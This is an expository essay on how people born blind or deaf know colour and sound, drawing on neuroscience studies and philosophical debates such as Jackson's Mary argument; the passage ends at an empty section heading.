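If sighted people know colours partly through vision and people born blind know them only through language and reasoning, the two groups might store this knowledge in different parts of the brain. Ella Striem-Amit, Alfonso Caramazza and colleagues tested this in 2018 by scanning the brains of people born blind and sighted people while they thought about concepts such as "red", "rainbow" and "justice". Young (2019) explains in *How do blind people who've never seen colour, think about colour?* that "red" and "justice" involve different regions in sighted people, because one has a sensory quality and the other has a meaning learned through language. In people born blind, "red" and "justice" produced responses in the same area. Caramazza told the Harvard Gazette (2019) that red is as abstract for a blind person as virtue is for a sighted one, but added that the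 answer was still far from definitive.

In 2020, Xiaoying Wang, Yanchao Bi and colleagues, including Caramazza, tested whether fruits and vegetables of similar colours produced similar patterns of brain activity. In sighted people they did, both in areas that process colour when people see it and in part of the anterior temporal lobe, a region towards the front of the brain that is involved in meaning. In people born blind, they did so only in the anterior temporal lobe. Sighted people therefore seem to have two records of a banana's colour, one of which people born blind share. The extra record may be why colour influenced the sighted group's judgements in Connolly's experiment when nobody had mentioned it, although no one has tested the connection directly.

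The visual cortex of people born blind takes part in language, as the stimulation experiments showed, but Wang's team did not find knowledge of colour in the areas that handle colour in sighted people. Shape, unlike colour, can be felt, and the results for it are different. Dutriaux and Bottini review scans in which words for tools, large objects and actions activated the same supposedly visual areas in blind and sighted people, and in which one such area represented the shapes of objects in both groups. One explanation is that these areas store abstract information that does not depend on any sense. Dutriaux and Bottini raise another, that the areas may use different sensory information in each group, supporting a visual image of a cup in a sighted person and a felt one in someone born blind.

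## Does knowing about colour supply any of the experience of it?

Philosophers have argued since the 1980s about whether someone who had never seen colour, but knew every scientific fact about it, would know what red looks like. Their usual example is a scientist who can see, but the same question applies to the people born blind in these studies.

### Mary in the black-and-white room

In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined a scientist, Mary, who has always lived in a black-and-white room and studies the world through a black-and-white television. She learns all the physical information about what happens when people look at tomatoes or the sky and call them "red" or "blue". Jackson thought it obvious that she would learn something when she left the room and saw a colour. Most people seem to agree. In a survey cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia*, 82 percent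 of respondents said that Mary would not know, while in the room, what it is like to see red.

Jackson's target was physicalism, the view that everything in the world is physical. "Physical" is meant broadly here. It covers the workings of the eye and brain and even the results of psychological experiments, as long as one can state them without words for how experiences feel. The encyclopedia sets out the argument roughly like this:

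1. Before she leaves the room, Mary has complete physical knowledge about human colour vision.
2. So she knows every physical fact about it.
3. She nevertheless lacks some knowledge about human colour vision.
4. So there is some fact about it that she does not know.
5. So some facts about human colour vision are not physical.

Jackson's later paper *Mind and Illusion* explains why colour seems to be a special case. If you tell someone how forces hold water molecules together and how heating lets them escape, they will learn what boiling is. But nobody seems able to work out what seeing red is like from a physical explanation of this kind. Jackson has since given up the argument and accepted physicalism.

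The part of the argument most relevant to people born blind is its third claim, that someone could know all the science and still lack some knowledge about colour vision. Many physicalists accept this too, but they disagree about what is missing.

### A scientist who saw no colour

Other versions of the story are about blind or deaf people. Herbert Feigl asked in 1958 what a seeing person knows that someone born blind could not. In 1966, Paul Meehl imagined two people who both knew everything about the brain, one of them born blind, and assumed that the blind one would not know what red looks like. In the same year as Jackson's paper, Howard Robinson described a deaf scientist who knows all the physics and physiology of hearing.

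Someone born totally blind lacks more than Mary does. Mary sees light, shadow and edges and is missing only hue, whereas a person born totally blind has no experience of brightness either. Mary also has a normal visual system and needs only to leave her black-and-white room to see colour. An adult born blind might see nothing even with new eyes, if the visual cortex has lost the capacity for vision.

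However, no real person has Mary's complete knowledge. Daniel Dennett and others argue that if Mary knew everything physical, she could work out what colours look like, and that we doubt this only because we can't imagine knowing so much. On this view, a real blind person's ignorance of what colours look like proves nothing, because they may not know enough science. But the encyclopedia points out that even if study could let Mary imagine blue, it probably could not do the same for someone whose visual system cannot produce visual experience.

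The closest real person to Mary was Knut Nordby, a Norwegian vision scientist born with complete achromatopsia. In this inherited condition, the cones, the retinal cells that provide colour and daylight vision, do not work, so people who have it see with their rods, which serve other people mainly in dim light. Nordby's *Vision in a Complete Achromat* describes a world of black, white and grey in which red is nearly black. He knew the physics of colour, the physiology of colour receptors and what colours have meant in the history of art, yet he wrote that "nothing of this can help me to understand the true nature of colours".

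Nordby's testimony counts against the idea that expert knowledge supplies part of the experience of colour. He knew far more about colour than most people who see it, and he reported that this gave him none of the experience. His testimony does not refute Dennett, because Nordby did not know everything about colour.

He could also pass for someone with colour vision. As a child, he grew tired of people who found it funny to ask him the colours of scarves and ties, so he memorised the colours of his own clothes and learned rules for other things. Glass that looked very dark to him was usually cobalt blue, and slightly lighter glass was usually bottle green. One family friend thought his only problem was that his parents had never taught him the names of colours, and she tried in vain to teach him. But he did no better than chance at guessing the hue of a patch of light when colleagues let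 him use any trick he liked and tried to defeat each one.

### Knowing how, and being acquainted

The philosopher David Lewis agreed that Mary lacks something while she is in the room, but denied that it is information. Lewis (1983), in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, uses the example of Vegemite, a yeast spread. Someone who has tasted it can recognise the taste, imagine it and predict by imagining it whether they would want a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. Lewis thinks that knowing what Vegemite tastes like consists only of these abilities. In *What Experience Teaches* (1988), he lists them as the abilities to remember, imagine and recognise the experience.

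Lewis supports this with an imaginary machine. One part of it stores whatever people tell it and reasons from that. Another part makes a template of each pattern it scans and uses the template to spot the pattern later. The machine need not be able to make a template from a description alone. If it has a full description of a pattern it has never scanned, it has all the information about the pattern but lacks the ability to spot it with a template. Lewis suggests that people may be like this.

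On Lewis's view, a person born blind could know every fact about red. This fits the evidence that blind people understand why things have the colours they do, and it explains why Nordby's studies didn't help him understand what colours are like. Janet Levin objects that experience does teach facts, since someone who sees an unfamiliar colour learns which other colours it resembles. Michael Tye defends Lewis by replying that a person can learn such facts in other ways. Marmor's findings support Tye, because some people blind since infancy had learned that orange lies between red and yellow.

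The ability in question must be an ability to recognise an experience, not just a coloured thing. Nordby's teacher at school put up cards with red vowels and black consonants. The red and black letters looked the same colour to him until one dark morning, when someone switched on the lights and the vowels turned dark grey. From then on he could sometimes pick out red things by comparing how grey they looked under different lamps, but he did not know what red looks like.

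Other objections concern people who can see. Earl Conee and Torin Alter describe someone who cannot imagine colours but is staring at something green. That person surely knows what it is like to see green, at least while looking. People with aphantasia may be real examples. Conee also describes Martha, who can visualise any shade between two that she knows. She has never seen cherry red, but if told that it lies midway between burgundy and fire red, she could imagine it, much as Hume's man could imagine his missing blue. Until she does, she has the ability without knowing what cherry red is like. A defender of Lewis could reply that Martha lacks the ability to remember the shade, but if that ability is required, the hypothesis does not easily fit someone who is seeing a colour for the first time and has nothing yet to remember.

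The objection that matters most for people born blind comes from a variation on Mary's story. Martine Nida-Rümelin imagines Marianna, who leaves a black-and-white room for one with coloured paintings and furniture, but no banana, view of the sky or anything else whose colour she already knows about. She now sees blue, but may think it is the colour other people call "red". She corrects this false belief when she sees the sky. An ability can't be true or false, so at least part of what she gains seems to be knowledge of a truth.

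A person could also have a colour experience without knowing which colour it was. Even if the college student who dreamed of a white tablecloth did have a visual experience, she had no way of checking that "white" was the right word for it.

Conee proposes that Mary gains a third kind of knowledge, acquaintance, which means being as directly aware of something as possible, roughly as someone knows a city from having walked its streets. The most direct way to be aware of a colour as we experience it is to have that experience. On this view, a person born blind could know every truth about red without being acquainted with it. Tye, who used to defend a different answer, adopted this one in 2009.

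This view describes the blind person's situation accurately but explains little. Brie Gertler objects that physicalists who hold it must explain why having an experience should be the most direct way to know a physical property, when other physical properties have no such privileged route. Alter adds that acquaintance with a colour may enable someone to learn a new truth about it, which would bring Jackson's problem back.

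### One fact under two concepts

Most physicalists who reply to Jackson accept that Mary learns a truth but deny that she learns a new fact. Someone can know that Mark Twain was a writer without knowing that Samuel Clemens was, although they were the same man and there is only one fact to know. On this view, Mary already knew all about the experience of red through scientific concepts. When she leaves the room, she comes to know it through a phenomenal concept, which is a concept of an experience that a person acquires by having that experience.

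Philosophers disagree about how such concepts work. Brian Loar argued that having one is being able to recognise the experience when it occurs. Katalin Balog argues, as David Papineau once did, that a person thinks about an experience by using a sample of it, as one might say "the sound goes like this" and then make the sound. Both accounts imply that people born blind cannot have such a concept of red, because they have no experience of red to recognise or to use as a sample. Hume's copy principle would then be right about these concepts but wrong about another kind of idea.

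Most of the evidence about blind people's knowledge of colour concerns concepts of objects' colours, rather than phenomenal concepts, which are concepts of what experiences are like. David Chalmers, in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Knowledge Argument*, distinguishes the redness of an apple from the quality of the experience of looking at it. When people born blind reason about whether the next gem will also be green, they are thinking about the gem's colour. They could do this as well as anyone and still have no phenomenal concept of green.

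An opponent can turn the comparison with Mark Twain into an objection. People can fail to realise that Mark Twain is Samuel Clemens because they know him in two ways, for example as the author of certain books and as a neighbour. If Mary knows one experience in two ways, she presumably knows it through two of its properties, and the property she discovers outside the room may not be physical. Loar replies that a phenomenal concept picks out the experience directly, not through a further property. Both sides accept that someone who has never seen lacks the phenomenal concept.

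### Borrowing the concept of red

Derek Ball (2009) rejects that shared assumption in *There Are No Phenomenal Concepts*. He starts from examples by Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge. Putnam could not tell a beech from an elm, yet he could believe there were elms in the park. Burge imagines a man who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh. When his doctor tells him that arthritis affects only joints, the man accepts that he was wrong and doesn't say he meant a different disease. So he already had the concept of arthritis, although he misunderstood it, because he used the word as part of a community and let others settle what it applied to. Philosophers call a concept deferential if a person can have it in this way.

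Ball argues that the concept RED is deferential too, and that Mary has it before she leaves the room. She can agree with people outside that seeing red is more like seeing black than like hearing a trumpet play middle C, and to agree, they must be thinking the same thing. Once outside, she can say that she used to wonder what it is like to see red and now knows, which makes sense only if "red" expressed the same concept all along. If she acquired a new concept on leaving, she would also acquire absurdly many new beliefs, including the belief that what it is like to see red is not a number.

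The same reasoning applies to someone born blind. Suppose a woman born blind asks for a red scarf, and her friend says the one in her hand is orange. She puts it back, because she meant by "red" what her friend means by it. She can want something red, be wrong about whether it is red and wonder what red looks like, and each of these thoughts is about red itself, not a substitute built from warmth or danger. On this view, Locke's blind man also had the concept of scarlet, but he understood it poorly and was wrong when he compared it to a trumpet.

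Ball distinguishes what a person can think about from what they know about it. Competent talk about colour is good evidence that people born blind have the concept RED, but no evidence that they have experienced red. Ball does not claim to explain what Mary gains when she leaves the room, and leaves open whether it is an ability, a form of acquaintance or nothing at all.

In *Social Externalism and the Knowledge Argument*, Alter grants for the sake of argument that Mary has the concept while she is in the room, but says she has not mastered it. Similarly, someone who has heard of atoms and molecules may have the concept H2O, and may know in a thin sense that water is H2O, without understanding it as a chemist does. Alter thinks the knowledge argument and the reply based on phenomenal concepts can both survive if Mary masters the concept when she sees red.

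Ball anticipated this reply. The man with the thigh pain can learn what he is missing by asking his doctor, and a novice in chemistry can take a course. Nothing anyone could tell Mary would help her, so hers is not an ordinary case of half-understanding a word. The contrast is sharper with people born blind, because some of them know a great deal about colours and, by ordinary standards, understand the topic better than many sighted children. If mastering RED requires more than this, the extra requirement is the experience itself, and calling it "mastery" doesn't tell us what the experience contributes. Alter can answer that this is exactly what Jackson's argument was about. Alter's review, *Tye's new take on the puzzles of consciousness*, notes that the relevant "experts" on colour are the people who have had colour experiences, who need not be scientists.

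### Is the pattern of similarities enough?

All these replies treat what red is like as separate from its relations to other colours. Structural theories deny this. They hold that an experience's similarities to and differences from other experiences make it what it is, so red is whatever occupies red's place in the pattern. The evidence from blind people is harder to reconcile with this view. Seven of Marmor's 16 early blind students arranged colour names in roughly the usual circle. If knowing the pattern were enough, those seven should have had experiences of colour, or come close to having them.

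One answer is that a circle of nine colour names is too simple, because other things have a circular structure too. In the 1960s, Shepard, who later compared blind and sighted people's colour judgements, built tones that listeners hear as forming a circle, so that the pitch seems to keep rising in small steps but ends up back at the start. A person born blind can hear that circle, and nobody thinks this gives them an experience of colour. The theorist needs a more detailed pattern that only colour has.

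Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, compared patterns in this detail. They collected similarity judgements of 93 colours, which make 4,278 pairs, whereas Marmor's nine names make 36. They call the similarity relations among a person's experiences a "qualia structure". Researchers had usually compared two people's structures by assuming that one person's red corresponds to the other's. That assumption rules out in advance the possibility that my red is your blue, a point made in an earlier abstract with the same title.

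Their method makes no such assumption. Call the first group's table of differences *D*, so that *D*(*i*, *j*) is how different colours *i* and *j* look to that group, and call the second group's table *E*. A matching *M* gives the weight with which each colour in the first table corresponds to each colour in the second. The computer looks for the matching that minimises the sum, over all *i*, *j*, *k* and *l*, of

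(*D*(*i*, *j*) − *E*(*k*, *l*))² × *M*(*i*, *k*) × *M*(*j*, *l*).

The sum grows whenever two colours that look alike to the first group are matched with two that look different to the second. The method is like laying one unlabelled map over another and turning it until the distances agree. The researchers then count how many colours are matched with the same colour in the other group.

The tables of people with typical colour vision could be matched to each other in this way, but those of red-green colour-blind people could not be matched to them. *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* reports that the two groups' judgements correlated fairly well, at 0.57, yet the method matched only seven of the 93 colours correctly (7.53 percent). Guessing would match about one. Two patterns can therefore be roughly alike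 and still differ greatly in detail, so the blind students' circle does not show that they shared the sighted pattern.

These results come from comparing groups, and the team says that comparing individuals will need further studies, according to the University of Tokyo. IAI's *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken* disputes press reports that the work is the strongest evidence yet that people have the same experiences of colour. A match in structure shows that people with typical vision have the same experiences only if an experience is nothing more than its structure, and that is the claim in dispute.

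Asking for more detail helps the theorist less than it seems to. A blind mathematician, or Mary in her room, could memorise a colour scientist's formula for how different any two shades look and use it to fill in the whole table of 4,278 pairs correctly. The same method has matched sighted people's colour judgements with those of GPT-4. Unless the theorist accepts that knowing the table is enough for seeing colours, they must require the pattern to have a particular function as well as a particular shape.

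David Rosenthal's theory of quality spaces identifies the qualities of experience by their places in a space built from what a creature can tell apart by perceiving. Red is the quality that lets someone tell red things from others by sight. People born blind don't tell colours apart by sight, so on this theory they have no colour qualities, however well they know which colours are similar. Rosenthal adds that a quality can occur without being conscious, so even perceiving in the right way doesn't guarantee a conscious experience of colour.

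This fits what blind people say about themselves, but the theory now rests on the role of certain states in perception as well as on structure, and its defenders must explain whether every kind of perception counts. Someone born blind can use the EyeMusic to tell a few colours apart by ear. Engineers could build a better device, with sounds whose similarities matched those of colours exactly, though nobody seems to have done so. If a practised user could tell apart all the shades that sighted people can, and judged their similarities in the same way, the theory seems to imply that the user's experience would have the qualities of colour. If the user insisted that they heard only chords, the theorist would have to reject either the report or the theory.

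### Seeing colour late

Some people have gained working cones after a life without them, though no one has grown up in Mary's black-and-white room. In gene therapy for achromatopsia, a surgeon injects a harmless virus under the retina to carry a working copy of the faulty gene into the cones. McKyton and colleagues (2023), in *Seeing color following gene augmentation therapy in achromatopsia*, studied four patients who had received this therapy in one eye.

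The patients reported no dramatic change, and standard clinical tests showed no sign of colour vision. But they consistently said that red objects on dark backgrounds now looked different. They said that red "glows differently, shines, or appears on a different plane than the background" (Eyes On Eyecare, 2023), and one patient told McKyton that it was "like a different dimension" (Drug Discovery News).

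Red was the colour most likely to stand out. According to ScienceAlert, rods respond very little to long wavelengths, so the patients' rods may have responded too weakly to red light to mask the new signal from the cones. Rods' weak response to red is also why Nordby saw it as nearly black.

McKyton and colleagues tested whether the treated eye just saw red objects as brighter. Colours looked about equally light to both eyes, and as light as one would expect from rods alone, but only the treated eye could detect a coloured target. The patients were slow to find such targets among other items, so the colour did not stand out to them as it does for most people. The researchers conclude that the patients perceive something of colour, but in a very limited way that differs from normal colour vision.

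It is hard to say whether these patients have learned what red is like. They had known for years that tomatoes are red, and when the difference appeared they described it with words for depth and light. We would expect this from people with a new kind of experience and no word for it, but also if the new cones had made red surfaces shimmer or stand out without giving them a hue. *Testing Vision Is Not Testing For Vision* raises a similar worry about monkeys that received a gene for a missing cone pigment. Detecting more light of a certain wavelength does not show that colours look different to them, because their brains may still treat the altered cones as before.

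Other trials also had mixed results. *A demonstration of cone function plasticity after gene therapy in achromatopsia* describes four treated children aged 10 to 15. In two of them, the visual cortex began to show signals from the cones, laid out in the pattern of the retina. Researchers did not find these signals in nine untreated patients. *Gene Therapy for Achromatopsia*, a review, reports that colour vision improved in six of 23 participants in another trial. Years without colour may limit what the brain can do with the new signals. McKyton's patients were tested one to three years after treatment, and Medical Xpress (2023) reports little sign that their brains had adapted.

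People born with dense cataracts gain far more colour vision from treatment. The 11 newly sighted people who could not find the odd one out by its solid shape could find it by its colour. In 2024, Pawan Sinha's team reported that ten children who had gained sight late recognised objects much less well in pictures without colour than in colour pictures. Sighted children of the same age did equally well with both.

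Cataract patients had usually seen some colour before their operations. Cheselden wrote that people with ripe cataracts can mostly tell black, white and scarlet apart in strong light, and that the boy he treated could do so before the operation. Although the boy already had names for these colours and some experience of them, he did not recognise them afterwards as the colours he had known by those names, because his earlier ideas of them had been too faint. He thought scarlet the most beautiful colour, while black made him uneasy at first.

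A person who had never seen light would have only the words and whatever they knew about how colours are related. Marmor doubted that this would be enough to pick out the red thing on first seeing it. But C. L. Hardin thought that Mary could do so, and a person born blind might manage it by reasoning, as Leibniz thought Molyneux's man could. They might know that yellow is the lightest of the strong colours, that orange lies between yellow and red, and that some neighbouring colours on the colour circle are more steps apart than others. Given unlabelled patches and time to think, they could look for the arrangement that fits, as the Kawakita team's computer does with its two tables. Success would show that they had learned the structure of colour from language well enough to recognise it by sight, but not that they had known beforehand what red looks like, because they would still have had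 to see the patches.

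## What do people born deaf know and experience of sound?

Hume claimed that people born deaf can form no idea of sound, just as people born blind can form no idea of colour. The claim is harder to test for sound, partly because very few people have never heard anything. Atkinson, Gleeson and colleagues (2007), in *Exploring the perceptual characteristics of voice-hallucinations in deaf people*, note that few deaf people have no conception of sound at all. All 15 people born deaf in *The Neural Organization of Visual Information in the Auditory Cortex* (Tal, Sayal and colleagues, 2026) had hearing losses above 90 decibels in both ears, yet seven had worn hearing aids for between two and ten years. The aids generally let them perceive sound, but they could not tell a voice from another noise or say where a sound came from.

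Someone with no hearing can also feel some sound through the body, such as bass from a loudspeaker shaking the floor and the chest. A totally blind person has no comparable way to sense light, apart from feeling the warmth of a strong source.

Deafness can also deprive a child of language, whereas a blind baby hears people talk from the first day. More than nine in ten deaf children have hearing parents, most of whom know no sign language when the child is born. Only two of the 27 people in Atkinson's study had signed from birth, and 12 first learned to sign between the ages of 6 and 16. If an adult born deaf cannot describe an experience, the cause may be the lack of an early language rather than the lack of sound.

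### Learning what makes a noise

In 2018, Anna Trupiano, an American teacher of deaf children, described a pupil of about six who farted loudly in class and could not understand why people were looking. When Trupiano explained that hearing people can hear some farts, the children were horrified and wanted to know which ones. She told them that the ones they could feel moving were more likely to be audible. Landau and Gleitman's blind three-year-old had worked out that sight crosses a distance and that solid things block it. Trupiano's pupils were similarly learning that sound reaches people who are looking the other way, and how to use touch to predict what others might hear.

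The artist Christine Sun Kim, who was born deaf, has said that she grew up with rules about slamming doors, burping and scraping cutlery, and followed them as one follows the customs of a foreign country. Someone can know which actions are noisy, and who will mind, without ever experiencing the sounds.

Words for sound can take on meanings that fit a deaf person's own experience. Atkinson and colleagues explain that deaf people often use the British Sign Language signs usually translated as "hear", "shout" and "voice" for communication in either speech or sign. Someone can be "shouted at" without any sound. "Loud" may mean intrusive and hard to ignore, and "quiet" may mean that a voice is absent. A hearing interviewer who takes these words literally will think the speaker is claiming experiences of volume when they are not.

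Judging rhymes comes closer to testing what deaf people know about sound itself. Spelling is a good guide for "cat" and "hat", but it misleads for "hair" and "bear", which rhyme, and "foot" and "boot", which don't. Lip movements help somewhat, although several consonants look the same on the lips. In 1988, Ruth Campbell and Helen Wright found that deaf teenagers relied heavily on spelling when they judged whether words or the names of pictures rhymed. Brigitte Charlier and Jacqueline Leybaert reported in 2000 that deaf children whose families had used Cued Speech with them from an early age did about as well as hearing children. Cued Speech uses handshapes near the mouth to distinguish sounds that look alike on the lips. Residual hearing may have helped some of these children, but they seem to have learned mainly by eye which words sound alike, much as some of Marmor's blind students learned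 from conversation which colours look alike.

There is little other research on what people born deaf know about sound. Nobody seems to have asked them to arrange musical notes, instruments or voices by similarity, or to work out how an invented object would sound, as Kim's blind participants worked out whether the next gem would be green. People born deaf may know that a cello sounds lower than a violin and that a mouse squeaks, but how far such facts form a structure like the colour circle is unknown.

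### Thinking and dreaming in sign

Many hearing people experience some of their thinking as inner speech. When they remember a list of words, they tend to confuse words that sound alike, which suggests that they store the list as sounds or as the movements that produce them. In 1975, Ursula Bellugi, Edward Klima and Patricia Siple gave deaf students who had signed since childhood lists of signs to remember, and gave hearing students the same lists as spoken words. A hearing student might recall "vote" as "boat", while a deaf student might recall it as "tea", because the American Sign Language signs for "vote" and "tea" differ mainly in how the hand moves.

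Later work supports the idea that signers rehearse in sign. In the 1990s, Margaret Wilson and Karen Emmorey found that irrelevant hand movements disrupt deaf signers' memory for signs, much as muttering irrelevant syllables disrupts hearing people's memory for words. Atkinson and colleagues cite a 1997 experiment in which deaf people composing signed sentences in their heads used the brain regions that hearing people use for silent speech. They conclude that both groups think in a code based on the movements that produce language, with speakers planning mouth movements and signers planning hand movements.

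Inner signing explains how someone born deaf can have a continuous inner commentary with nothing auditory in it. It may feel like moving one's own hands, watching someone else's, or neither. We can't tell which from errors in remembering signs, because two signs that look alike also feel alike to make.

Dreams have been studied less in deaf people than in blind people. In 1960, the psychiatrist Jack Mendelson and colleagues reported that college students born deaf described frequent, vivid and brightly coloured dreams in which people communicated mainly in sign. In 2011, Ursula Voss and colleagues compared the dream reports of a few people born deaf and without speech with those of hearing people. The two sets of reports were much alike, and perceptions of sound were quite common in the deaf dreamers' reports. If those dreamers heard sounds, Hume was wrong that people born deaf can have no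 idea of sound. But a dreamer who writes that a friend "said" something may mean that the friend signed it, or that they simply understood it. The study included too few deaf dreamers to settle this, and visual words in blind people's dream reports raise the same doubt.

### Voices that make no sound

Schizophrenia often causes people to hear voices when nobody is speaking. In 1999, the psychiatrists Margaret du Feu and Peter McKenna published interviews with 17 patients who had schizophrenia or a related illness and had been profoundly deaf since before they learned to speak. Ten reported hearing voices, and five of those ten had been profoundly deaf since birth.

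According to Mind Hacks' *Do deaf people hear hallucinated voices* (2009), Du Feu and McKenna counted patients as hearing voices only if they were emphatic that they heard them and did not receive the message in some other way. When asked how a deaf person could hear, most patients shrugged or did not understand the question. One suggested "maybe talking in my brain", and another believed that God had restored his hearing. People with delusions often give thin explanations like these, so the answers are little evidence of what the experience was like.

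Other studies show how much the results depend on the questions asked. *Psychosis in the Deaf Population* (Sarwar, Hamoudeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that estimates of how many profoundly deaf patients with schizophrenia hear voices range from 12 to 83 percent. In a German sample of 67 patients deaf since before they learned to speak, 23 said they heard human voices, but only 11 could describe what the voices said. Seven saw people communicating with them, for example in sign.

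Some deaf patients have found it absurd to be asked what their hallucinated voices sound like. *The Representation of Agents in Auditory Verbal Hallucinations* quotes one reply to the researcher Alice Thacker: "How do I know? I'm deaf!" Thacker's patients described lip-reading a face they couldn't clearly see, or feeling that a persecutor was spelling words to them on fingers they couldn't make out.

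Atkinson, who is deaf, designed a study to avoid imposing hearing people's ideas on patients. All 27 participants had a diagnosis of schizophrenia and had experienced voices. Their deafness ranged from mild to profound, and 21 had been deaf from birth. Instead of asking open questions, she gave them 94 illustrated cards, each with a statement, and signed the statements to those who preferred sign. The statements separated sound from communication, so that "Voice sounds like shouting" and "Voice shouts in my mind" had different translations. Participants sorted the cards into "yes", "no" and "not sure", then sorted the "yes" cards by how often each experience occurred. The researchers used a statistical method to group participants who had sorted the cards similarly.

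The largest group had seven people, all profoundly deaf or unable to make use of the little they heard. They were sure the voices they experienced made no sound and thought questions about pitch and volume irrelevant, but they knew who was addressing them and understood the message easily. Most also had a faint, transparent image of hands or lips in the mind's eye. One man, whose voices were the pope and children from his deaf school, said that "hands and lips move and glow in my mind".

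People who had heard speech described something different. A woman born moderately to severely deaf, who had never learned to sign, clearly heard a character from the television soap *EastEnders* talking to her. She also heard her sister talking to her in bed at night, but when she put in her hearing aids to check, nothing was there. Another woman, born with a mild to moderate hearing loss, felt a man shouting through her stomach and could not say whether she heard him. Two people born deaf in developing countries, who had learned their first language, British Sign Language, only after moving to Britain, felt that someone was criticising and persecuting them. They could not say in what language, and they had no image of hands or lips.

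Atkinson and colleagues explain this through inner speech. According to a widely held theory, a hallucinated voice is a thought in words that the person fails to recognise as their own. A hearing person's verbal thoughts are closely tied to the sound of speech, so the misidentified thought seems audible. A signer's thoughts are tied to the hands and lips, so the person experiences it as signing or mouthing, or as a message with hardly any sensory form. Someone who learned a language very late may have only a sense that someone is hostile.

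The study's conclusion that none of the people born profoundly deaf reported hearing a voice covers only the 17 participants whose answers fitted only one pattern. The study lists 13 people as profoundly deaf from birth. By the published scores, nine of them came closest to the silent pattern. But a woman who fitted no pattern cleanly came closest to the one in which voices are audible, and another came closest to the one in which people cannot tell whether they are. Either might have heard some sound through a hearing aid. The study is good evidence that voices are usually silent for people who have never heard speech, but weaker evidence that they always are.

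*The speaker behind the voice* describes patients who can hear but report "soundless voices", which supports the case that deaf patients' voices can also be silent. It argues that many such experiences are hallucinations of being communicated with, which are auditory in most people. Deaf patients who insist that they "hear" a voice may therefore be truthfully reporting the experience of being addressed, even if they experience no sound. But researchers now risk interpreting every such report as silent, just as the coders of blind people's dreams tended to read "see" as a figure of speech.

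### Ringing in an ear that has never heard

Tinnitus is a ringing or buzzing with no source outside the body, and it often follows hearing loss. A person born deaf in both ears might not recognise the sensation. Researchers can avoid this problem by studying people who are deaf in only one ear, who know what ringing sounds like from the other ear and can say whether they hear it on the deaf side.

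People who lose the hearing in one ear as adults often develop tinnitus there, while people born deaf in one ear seem not to. *Lateralization Pattern of the Weber Tuning Fork Test* describes animal and human studies that suggest this, and adds that Lee and colleagues found no tinnitus in the deaf ear of adults who had lost hearing in that ear before age 20. Jos Eggermont and Andrej Kral argued in 2016, from work on cats born deaf in one ear, that tinnitus requires earlier hearing.

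One proposed explanation is that the brain constantly predicts what its senses will deliver. When an ear that used to work stops sending signals, the brain fills in what it has learned to expect, and the person hears a phantom sound. If the ear has never worked, the brain has learned no such expectations and has nothing to fill in. *The Neural Bases of Tinnitus* makes the same prediction for a different reason. It proposes that the fast processing whose loss leads to tinnitus develops only through hearing, so people born deaf cannot lose it.

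Neither explanation fits easily with the age limit of 20. Someone whose left ear failed at 15 had 15 years to form expectations. Perhaps the auditory system must finish developing before it can produce phantoms, or perhaps a young brain adapts too well to the loss. Visual dreams have a similar but much earlier age limit, as people who lose their sight before age five seldom have them.

These results fit poorly with a simple reading of Hume. People born deaf in one ear have heard ringing through the other, so by the copy principle they already have the idea of it, yet they have no phantom ringing on the deaf side. Phantom ringing seems to depend on the history of the ear's pathway, not on whether the person has ever had the sensation.

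The evidence on people deaf in both ears is less clear. One of the patterns in Atkinson's study included tinnitus, and two women defined it, one deafened at 12 and the other born profoundly deaf. The summary describes them together, so it does not establish that the woman born deaf heard ringing.

### Feeling a beat

Skin responds to vibrations of up to roughly 1,000 cycles per second, which overlaps with the lower part of the range of hearing. *Vibration-induced auditory-cortex activation in a congenitally deaf adult* (Levänen and colleagues, 1998) reports that vibrating the fingers and palm of one deaf signer's left hand activated the auditory cortex, which responded differently to 180 and 250 cycles per second. Six hearing people showed no such response. However, they were between 26 and 37, and *Somatosensory processing in deaf and deafblind individuals* gives the signer's age as 77,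 so age might explain part of the difference.

Edward Auer and colleagues found stronger evidence in 2007 by scanning deaf and hearing adults. Vibration activated auditory areas in both groups, but more strongly and widely in the deaf group. The headline of HealthDay's article, *Deaf 'Hear' Vibrations*, gives the popular interpretation, but the article also quotes the co-director of New York University's cochlear implant centre, who warned that activity on a scan "doesn't necessarily translate into function".

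In *Vibrotactile beat sensitivity in deaf individuals* (July 2026), Gilmore, Pham and Russo tested 17 deaf adults, nine of them deaf from birth, and 16 hearing adults on a chair that shook the back and thighs in time with a drum track. None of the deaf participants used a cochlear implant or regularly wore hearing aids. The hearing participants listened to white noise so they could not hear the chair. Everyone tapped along to a plain metronome and to a house rhythm, which adds snare drum and cymbal between the main beats. The deaf group tapped more steadily overall because they did better on the house rhythm, and their brain waves followed the beat more strongly.

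Gilmore and colleagues don't claim that feeling a rhythm this way is as precise as hearing it, because they didn't test the hearing group listening to the track. They also had too few participants to analyze people born deaf separately from those who had once heard. The researchers suggest that deaf people may have more experience of music as vibration, for example in clubs, and this practice may explain the result.

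Sensitivity to touch varies among deaf people. *Feeling vibrations* (Levänen and Hamdorf, 2001) reported enhanced sensitivity in people born deaf. But in another study, at least 60 percent of children with certain inherited forms of deafness were much worse than hearing children at detecting slow vibrations. Some genes that the ear needs may also matter for the nerve endings in the skin, so the cause of deafness may also impair the ability to feel sound as vibration.

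Whether feeling a beat counts as hearing depends partly on what "hearing" means. If hearing is detecting the vibrations that make up sound, the deaf people in the chair heard the drums through their backs, but these studies don't show that they had the kind of experience people get through their ears. Rhythm can be felt, seen and heard, so it is a common sensible, like shape. A deaf person can know a rhythm by touch as fully as a blind person can know a cube. Timbre, the quality that distinguishes a flute from a violin playing the same note, has no obvious counterpart in touch.

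The percussionist Evelyn Glennie, who is profoundly deaf, describes hearing as a specialised form of touch. But she could hear as a child and went deaf over several years, so vibrations may call up remembered sounds for her, much as a voice calls up colours for some late blind users of the vOICe.

### What the auditory cortex does instead

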